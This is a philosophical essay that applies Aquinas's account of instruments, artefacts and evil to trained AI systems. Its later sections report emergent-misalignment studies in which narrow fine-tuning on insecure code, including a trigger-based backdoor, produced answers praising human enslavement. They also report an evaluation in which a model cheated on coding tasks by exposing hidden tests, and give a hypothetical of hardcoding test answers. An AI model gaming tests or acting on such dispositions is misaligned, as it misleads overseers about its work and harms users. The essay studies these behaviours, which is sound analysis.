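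Aquinas's theory does not settle whether to restrict guns, since kitchen knives also change what their users can do. Whether to restrict a weapon depends on how much difference it makes and what else people use it for, and here Stevenson relies on statistics. He reports that Americans make up just over 4 per cent of the world's population and own 42 per cent of its guns, while their rates of mental disorder are in line with those of other developed countries. Aquinas's theory does support Stevenson's more general point that there is no need to choose between causes. Someone can consistently want fewer guns on sale and hold police officers responsible for the people they shoot.

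### Two shelves from one plank

Suppose a woman has a plank 160 cm long and wants two shelves from it, each 80 cm long.

She first does the job with a hand saw. She measures the plank, marks the middle, pushes the saw and stops when the wood comes apart. The purpose, the line and the force all come from her. The cutting comes from the saw, which turns a thin strip of wood into dust. If the strip is 2 mm wide, the two shelves add up to 159.8 cm. However careful she is, she cannot get two full 80 cm shelves out of this plank with this saw, because of the width of its teeth.

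With a power saw, she still chooses the line, but a motor now supplies most of the force. The blade is thicker and removes, say, 3 mm. If the blade jams, the motor can throw the saw back at her, which a hand saw cannot do because only her arm drives it. The power saw is more like the smith's fire than an axe in that it has an activity of its own, which she starts and steers. The shelves still follow the plan in her mind, apart from the missing 3 mm.

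The third time, she types her request into a language model and asks for a cutting list, which a computer-controlled saw at a local workshop will follow. The workshop's blade also removes 3 mm, so nobody can do exactly what she has asked. The model might put the cut in the middle, which gives two shelves of 79.85 cm, or it might give her one shelf of 80 cm and another of 79.7 cm. It might reply that the plank is too short, or it might ignore the width of the blade. She chose the plank and the number and length of the shelves. The model determines where the cut goes and whether she hears about the problem before the workshop starts cutting.

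The shelves from the first two jobs resemble what the woman had in mind, as the couch resembles the craftsman's art, and her saws affected only how the wood came apart. In the third job, the tool supplied part of the plan. If she never thought about the width of the blade, she had no view about where to put the cut, so its position cannot resemble anything in her mind. Suárez called this kind of contribution a determinant, and here it shapes much more of the result than a saw's does.

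Suárez also reports a definition on which an instrument is the principal cause of some earlier effect, from which the final effect results. By this definition, a saw is the principal cause of the cuts and an instrumental cause of the bench. Suárez prefers to define an instrument as something that helps produce an effect nobler than itself, but the other definition describes the third job well. The model is the principal cause of the choice between 79.85 cm and 80 cm, and an instrumental cause of the shelves.

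The language model differs from the hand saw in more than degree, even though the woman didn't intend the saw's missing 2 mm either. She can measure the width of the saw's teeth once, subtract it every time and rely on the result. She has no such measurement for the model, which may deal with the problem differently if she rewords her request. A carpenter would also have chosen where to cut, but she could have asked him what he meant to do about the blade and held him to his answer. As an animate instrument, the carpenter makes this choice by his own will, while the model, if it has no mind, makes it without a will.

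Aquinas thinks that in making the couch the axe has no action separate from the carpenter's, but he also thinks that a thing must contribute something of its own to be an instrument at all. The claim that an instrument transmits *only* its user's intention is therefore not a fair reading of him, though it is right about the first point. By his standard, a language model that added nothing to its user's request would not be an instrument.

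## Where a trained system's dispositions come from

A language model adds things to a tenant's letter that he never asked for, as we would expect of a tool from Aquinas's theory. A saw adds the cutting action of its teeth, which a smith made for that purpose. But nobody at the company that trained the model decided that letters about boilers should mention the council. That tendency came out of training. On Aquinas's account, an instrument adds what its form allows. No one designed the model's form the way a smith designs a saw, so the account may not fit the model.

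### Beds, knives and a doctor who cures himself

In Book II of his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, which appears in English as *The Principles of Natural Science*, Aquinas separates artefacts from natural things. Animals, plants and the elements have a source of motion and rest in themselves, where "motion" includes growth and changes of quality as well as movement from place to place. A bed or a coat has such a source only through its material. A dropped knife falls because it is iron, and the lump of iron the smith forged it from would have fallen in the same way.

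Antiphon, a Greek thinker whom Aristotle criticises, argued that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sprouted, it would put up a shoot and not another bed. He concluded that the wood was the bed's real nature and the shape only a passing feature, and he thought the same of animals and everything else in nature. Aquinas accepts this conclusion about beds but rejects its extension to natural things. Human beings come from human beings, so the human form arises by birth, unlike the form of a bed.

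A source of change inside a thing is its nature only if it belongs to the thing because of what the thing is. A doctor who cures himself has the medical skill in him, but he cures as a doctor and recovers as a patient, and most patients are not doctors. Aquinas says all artefacts are like this doctor, since none has in itself the principle of its own making.

An artefact's form must therefore come from somewhere else, and Aquinas locates it in the maker's mind. In *Whether there are ideas?*, an article about God in the *Summa*, he says that unless a thing arises by chance, a likeness of its form already exists in whatever produces it. Sometimes the likeness exists naturally, as when fire lights another fire or a man fathers a child. In a builder it exists as something he understands, and he tries to make the house like the one he has conceived.

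The next article, *Whether ideas are many?*, adds that a builder cannot conceive a whole house without an idea of each of its parts. Aquinas uses this point against people who thought that God made only the first creature and left it to make the next. He reasons that if God intended the order of the whole universe, God must have an idea of everything in it.

Aquinas defines an idea more strictly in *Question Three* of *De veritate*. An idea, or exemplar, is a form that a thing imitates because its maker intends the imitation. Painters often produce a face that resembles someone by chance, and Aquinas denies that they painted it *according to* that person's form. The maker must also have set the end himself. The archer, not the arrow, chooses the target. Similarly, a father does not decide that his child will be human, so the father's form is not the child's exemplar. The exemplar can be outside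 the maker's mind, as when a painter intentionally copies a sitter's face.

### The clock and the ship

Aquinas comes closest to discussing machines in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?*, another article of the *Summa*. An objector describes a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads. It sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination.

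Aquinas replies that a mover's power shows in the movement of whatever it moves. An arrow flies straight at its target as if it could reason, but the reason belongs to the archer. He says the same of clocks and all other man-made machines. Natural things are related to God's art as artefacts are to ours, so the hound's cleverness comes from an inclination that God gave it. Aquinas's evidence is that all animals of the same nature act in the same way. In the *Physics* commentary he notes that every swallow builds the same kind of nest, whereas builders can vary their houses because they judge the form of what they build.

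Aquinas's reply is a good answer to a common inference about language models. Someone who reads a well-argued letter from a model and concludes that the model must have reasoned is arguing as the objector did about the hound. Order in a thing's output shows that there was reason somewhere. In a clock's case the reason was the clockmaker's, who worked out which wheels would turn the minute hand twelve times for each turn of the hour hand. No engineer worked out the order in the model's letter in that way.

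Uniformity is weaker evidence about machines than it was about swallows. A model can answer the same request with two different letters because its choice of words is partly random. By Aquinas's sign, this variety might seem to show judgment, but it shows no more judgment than the variety in rolls of dice.

His other comparison comes from the *Physics* commentary, where he answers people who thought that nature could not act for an end because it does not deliberate. Aquinas says that skilled craftsmen do not deliberate either. A writer does not stop to consider how to shape each letter, and a harpist who deliberated over every chord would seem a beginner. Deliberation makes up for gaps in a skill, so an agent that does not deliberate may still have an end.

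Aquinas then says that nature and art seem to differ only in that nature works from inside a thing and art from outside. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, nature would produce ships just as art does now. He concludes that nature is a kind of divine art "impressed upon things", which moves them to a definite end, as if a shipbuilder could give his timbers the power to move themselves into the form of a ship.

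In this comparison, a thing's source of motion can be given to it and still be its own. *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* makes the same point, that in Aquinas's view God gives every created cause its own way of causing and works through it. The self-building ship therefore seems a better picture of a trained system than the clock. Once training starts, developers do not set the parameters by hand, and the resulting system does things they never wrote into it.

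Aquinas's comparison fails for a language model in two ways. His timbers move themselves, whereas a separate program changes a model's parameters during training, and the parameters stay fixed once the model is in ordinary use. His shipbuilder also gives the timbers a power to reach a form he already has in mind, but a model's developers have no such form in mind for its parameters.

### Three planks and two numbers

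A simple example shows what a developer does have in mind. Suppose a programmer wants to predict what a timber yard charges for a plank, and has three receipts: £4 for one metre, £7 for two and £10 for three. She decides that her program will multiply the length by one number, *w*, and add another, *b*, and that she will measure its failure by the average squared error. She sets both numbers to zero, so the program predicts £0 for every plank, and the average squared error is (16 + 49 + 100) ÷ 3 = 55.

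A standard procedure then calculates how the error would change if each number rose slightly. At the start, the error falls at a rate of 32 for each unit of *w* and 14 for each unit of *b*. The procedure raises each number by a tenth of its rate, to *w* = 3.2 and *b* = 1.4. The predictions are now £4.60, £7.80 and £11, and the average squared error is about 0.67. After many more steps, the numbers settle at *w* = 3 and *b* = 1, where the error is zero.

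The programmer chose the receipts, the kind of sum and the measure of failure, and the procedure found the 3 and the 1, which she never had in mind. Her program is also disposed to price planks that are not in the receipts. It will price a twenty-metre plank at £61 whether or not any yard sells one. But because there are only two numbers, she can look at them and understand that the yard charges £3 a metre and adds £1 to every sale.

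Developers of language models make the same sorts of choice. They choose the training text, the general design of the program and the measure of success, but not the parameters that result. They have in mind what the system should do and the type of program that might do it, but they have no idea, in Aquinas's sense, of the particular arrangement of parameters that makes it work. This arrangement is the nearest thing the model has to a form.

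People call a house its builder's work even though he does not conceive the grain of every beam. He does not need to, because the walls and roof do their jobs by an arrangement he did conceive. A language model's makers did not conceive the arrangement that makes it write letters. The designs of its layers and its training schedule are fully their ideas, but the untrained copy that would have given the tenant gibberish had the same design.

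Aquinas knew Empedocles' theory that well-adapted things could arise without a prior idea of them. Empedocles, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, supposed that the elements first combined in all sorts of ways. Many combinations, including creatures that were half ox and half man, perished. Those that happened to be fit for survival lasted, though they only looked as if they had been made for a purpose.

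Training resembles Empedocles' world in that it starts from random numbers and favours whatever fits. Its steps are not random, however, because the procedure calculates which direction will reduce the error, using a measure that somebody chose. Aquinas argued against Empedocles that what happens always or usually cannot happen by chance, and so must happen for an end. In training, the end is easy to find because the developers set it. They wanted good predictions or well-rated answers, and the system does not come to give them by chance.

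Aquinas also argued that mistakes are evidence of an end. A scholar can write incorrectly, and a doctor can prescribe the wrong drink, only because writing and medicine aim at something. With a trained system, unlike the scholar, there is a question of which end to judge by, because the developers' measure of success can differ from what they wanted. Suppose raters prefer long answers, and training gives a model a habit of padding. The padding is a success by the raters' measure, but a developer who wanted clear answers would be right to call it a mistake, because she chose that measure for the sake of clarity.

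### What a trained system resembles

Aquinas's couch resembles the carpenter's art, and a trained system ought likewise to resemble something. In the timber example, the program's two numbers match a rule that was in the mind of the yard's owner, whom the programmer may never have met. She wanted to copy his prices, as a painter copies a sitter, so by the standard of *Question Three* his rule can count as an outside exemplar. But a painter looks at the face he is copying, whereas the programmer knew the rule only as "however this yard sets its prices" until the program had copied it.

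For a language model, the counterpart of the sitter is the many people whose writing it was trained on. Its developers want it to continue a text as people would, so they deliberately copy the patterns in an enormous quantity of human writing, though they do not know what most of those patterns are. The mention of the council in the tenant's letter probably comes from one of these patterns, while the letter's courtesy may owe more to later rounds of training.

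Photography is a closer comparison here than portrait painting. A photographer who takes a picture of a busy street may find, when she enlarges it, that a man in the corner is picking a pocket. The camera recorded him in the same way as the shopfronts, and just as faithfully, but she meant to photograph the street and he was not part of her idea. By Aquinas's rule, her picture is "according to" the street and resembles the thief only by accident. Similarly, developers intend a trained system to resemble human writing as a whole, but it also acquires many particular likenesses that they did not intend and might have refused.

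This gives the maker's mind a smaller role than Aquinas did. The carpenter himself has the purpose, conceives the form and moves the tool. A model's developers have the purpose, but much of the form comes from the minds of writers who had no idea anyone would use their work this way.

### Virtues without a mind

Training gives a system lasting tendencies. Aquinas had a developed theory of such tendencies, although he applied it to people. He held that a habit is an acquired disposition to act well or badly in some respect, and that a virtue is a good habit. In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) asks whether an AI system could have virtues in this sense, and works with two definitions.

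On the thin definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power in a way that improves the agent. Unlike a natural inclination, it comes from repeated action. Thomists usually say that how a thing acts follows from what it is. Virtue partly reverses this, since a person becomes brave by doing brave things.

Tabaczek gives the example of a program that corrects spelling from a dictionary. After machine learning, it begins to recognise words the dictionary lacks, or to handle irregular verbs that users have typed in. It has acquired a new disposition, with a definite object, that makes it better at its work. Its designer may have foreseen this and arranged the conditions for it, but Tabaczek does not think a goal imposed from outside rules out virtue in the thin sense.

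Tabaczek thinks it is impossible in principle to produce properly human virtues, in Aquinas's full sense, in a machine. For Aquinas, the virtues of the mind include understanding, which grasps first principles such as that good should be pursued, and wisdom, which considers the highest causes. Moral virtues also involve emotions. The proper subject of these virtues is reason, and human reason belongs to an immaterial soul. A system without consciousness could still acquire stable dispositions towards certain kinds of action, and Tabaczek suggests speaking of "machine" prudence or justice if each is carefully defined. A medical program that weighs a patient's history and likely future before recommending a treatment might have machine prudence.

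Whether to stretch the words is partly a question about language. Theologians have long experience with such questions, because they have to explain how "wise" can apply to both God and a human being. In *Machine Learning and Theological Traditions of Analogy*, Davison proposes applying what they learned to the easier case of people and their computer systems. He says in an interview with Christ Church, Oxford, that scholars in the humanities and computer scientists talk past each other over words such as "remember" and "solve". A computer does not remember as a person does, but the two uses of the word are related, unlike the "bark" of a dog and the "bark" of a tree. "Disposition" seems to need less stretching than "prudence", because Aquinas already attributed inclinations to stones.

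Tabaczek raises an objection to his own view in a note. If training gives a system new tendencies of its own, these may be a rudimentary form of the inner purposiveness that Aristotle found in nature. He replies that such tendencies derive from principles engineers introduced. He also argues that an AI system is an elaborate collection of parts whose unity is accidental, so its directedness is accidental too.

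The fact that a model's dispositions come from engineers does little to show that they are external to it. Aquinas thought that natural things got their inclinations from God and that these inclinations were still their own. If getting a tendency from a maker made it external, nothing in nature would have an inner purpose, and his comparison with the self-building ship would make no sense. Tabaczek's point about unity is stronger. A dog is one thing, and its parts serve the life of the whole, whereas a language model is a file of numbers that engineers load onto many chips, copy, and delete. It is hard to say whether the file or one of its running copies would have a nature.

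### Six thousand pieces of bad code

In Tabaczek's example the designer foresaw and wanted the new disposition, but training can also produce broad dispositions that nobody foresaw. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) reported such a case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. The exchanges contained no opinions about people, power or AI.

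The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave human beings, and others gave a bored user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate fell to about 6 per cent. A separate model graded the answers, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgment, but the gap between the two versions is too wide for the grading to explain.

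The researchers trained one version on secure code, and it did not develop the problem, so extra training on code was not the cause. They trained another on the same flawed code, but in exchanges where the user explained that he needed insecure examples for a lesson on security. This version did not become broadly misaligned either. The assistant's code was just as unsafe in these exchanges, but supplying it was honest and helpful. The difference must lie in what the exchanges implied about the sort of assistant that would write such code without a warning.

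In a further test, the researchers trained a model on examples that contained flawed code only when the request included a particular trigger. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present but seldom otherwise. Someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found little wrong.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and found a pattern that became much stronger. Artificially strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. They called the pattern a "toxic persona" because the passages of ordinary training text that activated it most included many quotations from morally dubious characters. A few hundred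 examples of good behaviour were enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal.

The effect has held up in other models. The *Nature* version of Betley and colleagues' work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases, depending on the model. These results show that training can produce a disposition much broader than the behaviour in the examples. Because the training sets were deliberately constructed and rather odd, the results do not measure how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

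If the OpenAI researchers are right, the misaligned model resembled a type of villain many authors had written about. The people who first trained it were not imitating that villain, so by Aquinas's rule he was not their exemplar, just as a painter's exemplar is not a stranger whom the painted face happens to resemble. But the likeness was not a fluke, because it recurred when other people repeated the experiment. Those people knew what to expect, so they could train a model on the same code in order to get the villain. He would then be their exemplar, although the model itself might be no different.

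Aquinas's test depends on what the maker had in mind, so two identical products could get different results. Knowing what the maker intended is the best clue to what a saw will do, but it helps little in predicting what a trained system will do.

### Dog breeders, bakers and the definition of a tool

None of this obviously prevents a trained system from being an instrument. Davison, who counts machine learning as an instrumental cause, follows Aquinas's saying that "tools are for the worker" and concludes that people should treat them as means to human ends. In the interview he says that instruments "don't act; we act with them". This goes further than Aquinas, who holds that even an axe has an action of its own.

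Davison's main claim holds despite the unusual way trained systems acquire their dispositions, because Aquinas defines an instrument by how it works when someone uses it, not by how it got its form. Fire and horses get their forms from nature, but a smith or rider can still use them as instruments. So proving that trained systems are natural agents would not settle whether they are instruments.

People have also long made things without conceiving the inner arrangement that makes them work. A shepherd breeds herding dogs by watching them with sheep and choosing which to mate, without knowing about the nerves that produce the behaviour. A baker gets bread to rise without knowing what yeast is. Like the developers of a language model, they choose their materials and a standard of success, and other processes produce the inner arrangement.

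In those cases, though, the other source is a nature. A breeder modifies a form that dogs already inherit from their parents. Aquinas recognised three origins for a thing's form, namely a nature that reproduces itself, a mind that conceives the form, and chance. A language model does not fit neatly under any one of them. Its purpose comes from its developers' minds, many of its patterns come from the minds of writers, and some of the rest probably comes from the random numbers it started with. It is reasonable to call it an instrument whose form has a mixed origin, for which Aquinas had no example. It still resembles some instruments he did recognise, such as fire, which work by a form their user did not give them.

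The case for calling a trained system a natural agent rests on its dispositions. Unlike a knife's tendency to fall, which comes from its iron, a misaligned model's tendency to give bad advice does not come from its silicon chips, since the same chips can run a harmless program a second later. The tendency belongs to the trained system as such, and no one put it there on purpose. That sounds like the kind of source Aquinas calls a nature.

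An axe's sharpness also belongs to it as an axe, but this does not make axes natural. A nature is a source of motion, and a model does nothing until a machine runs it, though it can then go through many steps. The experiments give another reason for doubt. Training on six thousand examples turned a mostly well-behaved model into one that praised the enslavement of humanity, and training on a few hundred reversed the change in a model of this sort. Nobody can change a dog's nature so easily, though giving a dog bad habits is fairly easy. A habit, which Aquinas calls a second nature, can be stable even though training added it and more training can remove it.

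Learned dispositions are more like habits than natures. A person acquires habits through his own acts, which reason partly governs, whereas a separate program changes a model's parameters according to a measure the model did not choose. A trained system is best understood as an artefact with something like habits, which its makers can produce and correct without having had an idea of them beforehand.

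In Aquinas's example of a ship, the navigator knows little about timber but knows what shape a rudder should have, and the shipbuilder knows which wood to make it from. Aquinas ranks the art of using a ship above the art of building it because the ship's form is for its use. A navigator who dislikes his rudder can describe the one he wants, and the shipbuilder can replace it without changing the mast. When users complain about a language model, its developers can retrain it on examples of what they want, but this can also change behavior that the examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples that concerned only the code it wrote, and its statements about human beings changed too.

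## How a cause without a mind does harm

When developers retrain a model to correct one habit, they may damage another without intending to, through a training procedure that has no mind. Producing unintended effects is the mildest way an instrument might escape its user's control. Aquinas took it for granted that things without minds do harm. But he also thought that every agent, with or without a mind, tends towards something good, so he had to explain where the harm comes from.

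### Harm as a lack

The Latin word *malum*, usually translated as "evil", covers anything bad, including a blunt knife or a sore throat as well as a murder. In book III, chapter 6 of the *Summa contra Gentiles* (reproduced in English on a blog as Musings of Old Curmudgeon's *Contra Gentiles*, 2021), Aquinas defines evil in a thing as the lack of something the thing ought by its nature to have. Lacking wings is not an evil for a man, and neither is lacking blond hair, which he could have had but which his nature does not require. Lacking hands is an evil for a man but not for a bird.

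What a thing ought to have depends on what it is. When fire destroys some air, in Aquinas's physics, the air loses the form that made it air, and this is an evil for the air. The underlying matter is not harmed, because it can be complete with another form. In the same way, a hole is bad for a bucket but not for the tin it is made of. Aquinas similarly holds that every action ought to have a certain order, and that an action without it is bad.

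Aquinas then has to explain what could cause a lack. In the *Summa Theologiae* question titled *The Cause of Evil* in English, he goes through Aristotle's four causes. A lack has no form, because it is the absence of one, and no end, because it is the absence of order towards one. It does have something like matter, which is the good thing that suffers it, as blindness needs an eye. The efficient cause is harder to explain, because only something that exists can act, and Aquinas thinks that whatever exists is good insofar as it exists. Whatever causes an evil must therefore itself be good. He concludes that it causes the evil only accidentally (*per accidens*), by acting to bring about something else that the lack accompanies. For example, a man who builds a wall to block the wind causes the wall directly and the gloom in his neighbour's kitchen accidentally.

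The explanation of harm does not depend on the claim that everything is good insofar as it exists, which many readers will not accept. It requires only the weaker claim that a thing can do harm without tending towards harm. To explain how a mindless tool hurt a person, one can then ask what the tool was tending towards and how the harm came to be joined to that.

### The limp

A cause without a mind sometimes does harm because it is defective. Aquinas says that an action goes wrong when either its principal cause or its instrument is defective. Small children walk badly because their power of movement is still weak. A lame man may have plenty of power, but the leg he uses as an instrument is unfit for walking. *That the Cause of Evil is good*, a chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, uses the example of a crooked shin-bone. Aquinas says there that a defect in the instrument amounts to a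 defect in the agent, because the agent acts through both its power and its instrument. He also repeats a saying that evil has a *deficient* cause, not an efficient one. A weak agent acts by the power it has, and the fault in the result corresponds to the power it lacks.

Not every failure points to a defect of this sort. Aquinas says that a natural agent is defective only when it falls short of the power its nature should give it, so a candle is not defective because it cannot melt an anvil. The fault may also lie in the material. *Proposition CXIV*, a later scholastic account of the same doctrine, describes a carver who fails to finish a figure because the wood has a knot in the middle, though his skill and tools are sound. Likewise, a language model that accurately summarises a forged contract will give a false account of what two people agreed, and neither the model nor its user need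 be at fault.

Aquinas's best-known use of the limp comes in *The Cause of Evil*, where an objector argues that every effect of a lower cause comes ultimately from God, so God must cause evil. Aquinas replies that the movement in a limp comes from the power that moves the leg, and the crookedness comes from the curve of the bone. In the same way, whatever is real in a bad action comes ultimately from God, and the defect comes only from the defective creature.

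The division is just as useful for tools. Suppose a man pushes a supermarket trolley with a bent wheel, and it veers into a parked car. His push explains why the trolley was moving, and the wheel explains why it veered. Both act at the same time, as a sculptor and his chisel do.

Aquinas's example of the limp fits less well when a language model, asked to summarise a report, inserts a figure the report does not contain. A crooked bone contributes only a lack of straightness, whereas the model has added something. Aquinas could answer that the figure is as well formed as any other piece of text, and that its fault is still a lack, since nothing in the report corresponds to it. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't help us find the cause. We can find a trolley's faulty wheel by turning the trolley over, but we can't find the source of the invented figure by reading the model's parameters.

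### Fire, yeast and a blind horse

An agent with nothing wrong with it can also cause harm. Aquinas's example is fire, which tends to make other things like itself. It cannot give water the form of fire without depriving it of the form of water, so the water's destruction comes from the fire's own power. The stronger the fire, the more thoroughly it destroys what was there before. The destruction is still accidental, because fire tends towards heating things, not towards getting rid of water.

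*Proposition CXIV* uses a baker to show how much the cases differ. Flour from rain-damaged wheat makes heavy bread because the material is bad. Flat yeast makes bad bread because the yeast itself is weak. Yeast that is too active can also spoil a loaf by producing more alcohol than the baking drives off. The rest turns to acid and sours the bread, so using livelier yeast would make the next loaf worse.

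This suggests that we can tell the two routes apart by asking what would happen if the agent had more power. A child walks better as his legs get stronger, but a hotter fire does more damage. A developer can ask the same about an AI system's mistakes. A more capable model is likely to get right the sums that a small model gets wrong, but its persuasive false arguments are likely to be even more persuasive.

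Aquinas also gives an example in which strength makes a defect more harmful. In New Advent's *Question 58. The difference between moral and intellectual virtues*, an objector argues that moral virtue does not need intellectual virtue, because some people are naturally inclined to do good whatever their powers of judgment. Aquinas grants that such an inclination is a beginning of virtue, but says that the stronger it is, the more dangerous it may be without right reason to choose the means. For example, a man who is generous by temperament and never asks where his money goes can do more damage with a fortune than with a week's wages. Aquinas compares the inclination to a blind horse, which falls more heavily and hurts itself worse the faster it runs.

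The harm comes mostly from blindness and speed together, since a blind horse can stand safely in a stable and sighted horses gallop every day. A horse at 40 kilometres an hour has sixteen times the kinetic energy it has at 10, so falling into the same ditch would injure it far more. A rider can see for the horse, but he has less time to steer at a gallop than at a walk.

In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, the philosopher Willem Fourie describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps the abilities it acquired in training but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. AI researchers distinguish this from ordinary failure in unfamiliar conditions, when a system becomes incompetent. A delivery robot that bumps into walls in an unfamiliar building is like a lame horse. One that moves quickly and smoothly to the wrong room and leaves a patient's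 medicine there is more like the blind horse.

### Beside the intention, but not by chance

Aquinas calls harm of all these kinds "beside the intention". CCEL's *That Evil in things is beside the Intention of the Agent* defines this as whatever follows from an action and differs from what the agent intended. Aquinas's example is a man who means to eat honey but eats gall by mistake. He extends the definition to agents of every kind by arguing that an agent acts by the power it has, and so tends towards a result that matches that power. Anything that comes from a defect in its power is therefore beside its intention.

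*Proposition CXIV* says that "intention", applied to things without reason, such as fire, has two possible senses. By analogy, it can refer to the direct result that a thing's nature fixes for it. Literally, it can refer to the intention of God, who gave the thing its nature. With an artefact, the literal sense would refer to the intention of human beings. An effect of an AI system can therefore be beside the intention of its user or its developers, or, by analogy, beside the tendency of the system itself, and an effect that is beside one of these may not be beside the others. In the earlier example of a model that pads its answers because raters like long ones, the padding is beside the developer's intention but directly in line with the tendency that training produced.

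The word "beside" also invites an objection, which Aquinas states in the next chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles*. People say that what happens beside an agent's intention is a matter of luck, and luck is rare. The premise about luck comes from Aristotle, who observes in the *Physics* that nobody attributes to chance what happens always or for the most part. But evil is not rare, since one thing perishes every time another comes to be, and people do wrong constantly. So it seems that evil cannot be beside anyone's intention.

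In the chapter that Musings of an Old Curmudgeon reproduces, Aquinas replies that not everything unintended happens by luck. A man may drink wine for its sweetness without intending to get drunk, but if drunkenness follows always or frequently, it is not a fluke. It would be a fluke if it followed only in a few cases, as when a man shoots at a bird and kills a person. Aquinas applies the same rule to defects. If a certain kind of agent always or frequently has a defect, the bad results follow necessarily from that kind of agent, not by chance, as a crooked leg causes a limp at every step.

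The fact that nobody intended a harm therefore does not show that it was a fluke. A company that describes its product's bad behaviour as unintended may be telling the truth about its staff's intentions and still have a product that will do the same thing tomorrow. Emergent misalignment was likewise unexpected but repeatable.

Aquinas does not say how often a harm must occur to count as frequent, and for software the answer depends on whether we consider one user's conversation or the company's whole service. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of every ten thousand. For the person who receives it, this is as much bad luck as a stray arrow. But if the company runs ten million conversations a day, its chatbot gives such advice about a thousand times daily. The two views differ less for a medieval archer, who shot far fewer arrows. Because the company undertakes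 the whole service, by Aquinas's rule the bad advice regularly accompanies what it intends.

### Three scores for one model

A test from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be even to count a tool's successes when the tool gets round the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, was measuring the "50 per cent time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not a measure of how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

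METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, the software that lets a model take actions step by step. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. The word describes behaviour, so METR can use it without deciding whether a model has a mind. In one case, Sol submitted intermediate answers containing code to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

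METR worked out the time horizon in three ways, which differ only in how they treat the cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The bottom figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, since the longest of them take a person about a day. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not significantly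 better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate of cheating is not fixed the way the width of a saw blade is. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and reviewed the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

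The first and last rows describe the same attempts. The estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on whether every attempt that passes the check counts as a success or only those that do what the check was meant to test.

### A defective tool or a very good one?

A system that cheats in this way may be a bad tool, like a crooked leg, or a good one doing what its training rewarded, like a hot fire. METR does not trace Sol's cheating to a particular part of its training. But developers often train models to program by rewarding code that passes automatic tests, and a simple hypothetical example shows how this could teach a system to cheat.

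Suppose a system must write a program that gives the number of days in any month of any year, and five tests check January 2023, February 2023, April 2023, February 2024 and February 1900. One program applies the rule that February has 29 days whenever the year is divisible by four. It passes four tests and fails the last, because 1900 was not a leap year. A second program stores the five expected answers, copied from a file the system was not supposed to open, and returns 31 for everything else. It passes all five. The first program is right for all twelve months of 2025, and the second is right for seven.

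A training procedure that strengthens whatever scores best will make a system more likely to write programs of the second kind. Fourie reports a classification of the ways a measure can fail to match what it stands for. A measure may give the right qualities the wrong weights, substitute a different quality for the one its designers care about, or assess the right quality over too narrow a range. The five tests have the last fault because they check for correct answers in only five months.

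The resulting system can reasonably be called defective because it lacks the order towards a working calendar that its user needs from it. Aquinas also says, in *That the Cause of Evil is good*, that a lower agent acts without fail while it stays under the higher agent's power, and fails when it departs from that order, as an instrument does when it stops responding to its user's movement. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, and a system that uses them has in effect stopped responding to part of its instructions.

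The system does not lack power, however. Finding a hidden file and working out what it contains takes skill, and a weaker system would have written the first program, with its genuine mistake about 1900. Judged by the score, nothing is lacking. Fourie points out more generally that an artefact can malfunction relative to its makers' intention while still operating according to its actual structure.

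Evil is the lack of something due, and for Aquinas what is due to an artefact depends on what it is for. The hole is bad for the bucket because people want to use the bucket to carry water. As with the padded answers, the developers chose their measure for the sake of something else, here a working calendar, so they should judge the system by the calendar. In *That Evil is an Accidental Cause*, a chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says that evil can also be a cause in the order of ends, because pursuing an end that is not due gets in the way of the one that is. Here, passing the tests got in the way of producing a working calendar. The system is a defective programming tool, and its defect does damage through its strength.

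A programming assistant that only maximises its score is defective even if it never had any order towards its user's purposes, because its developers made it to serve those purposes. In the same way, a knife sold without an edge is a bad knife even if it never had an edge to lose, because the smith made and sold it for cutting. Someone might object that such a system has lost nothing and is perhaps a different kind of thing from a programming assistant, just as a man is not defective for lacking wings. This would be a good argument about a natural thing, which nobody made for a purpose. It also has more force for a system that its developers built only for research on how scores go wrong, since they wanted to see it cheat.

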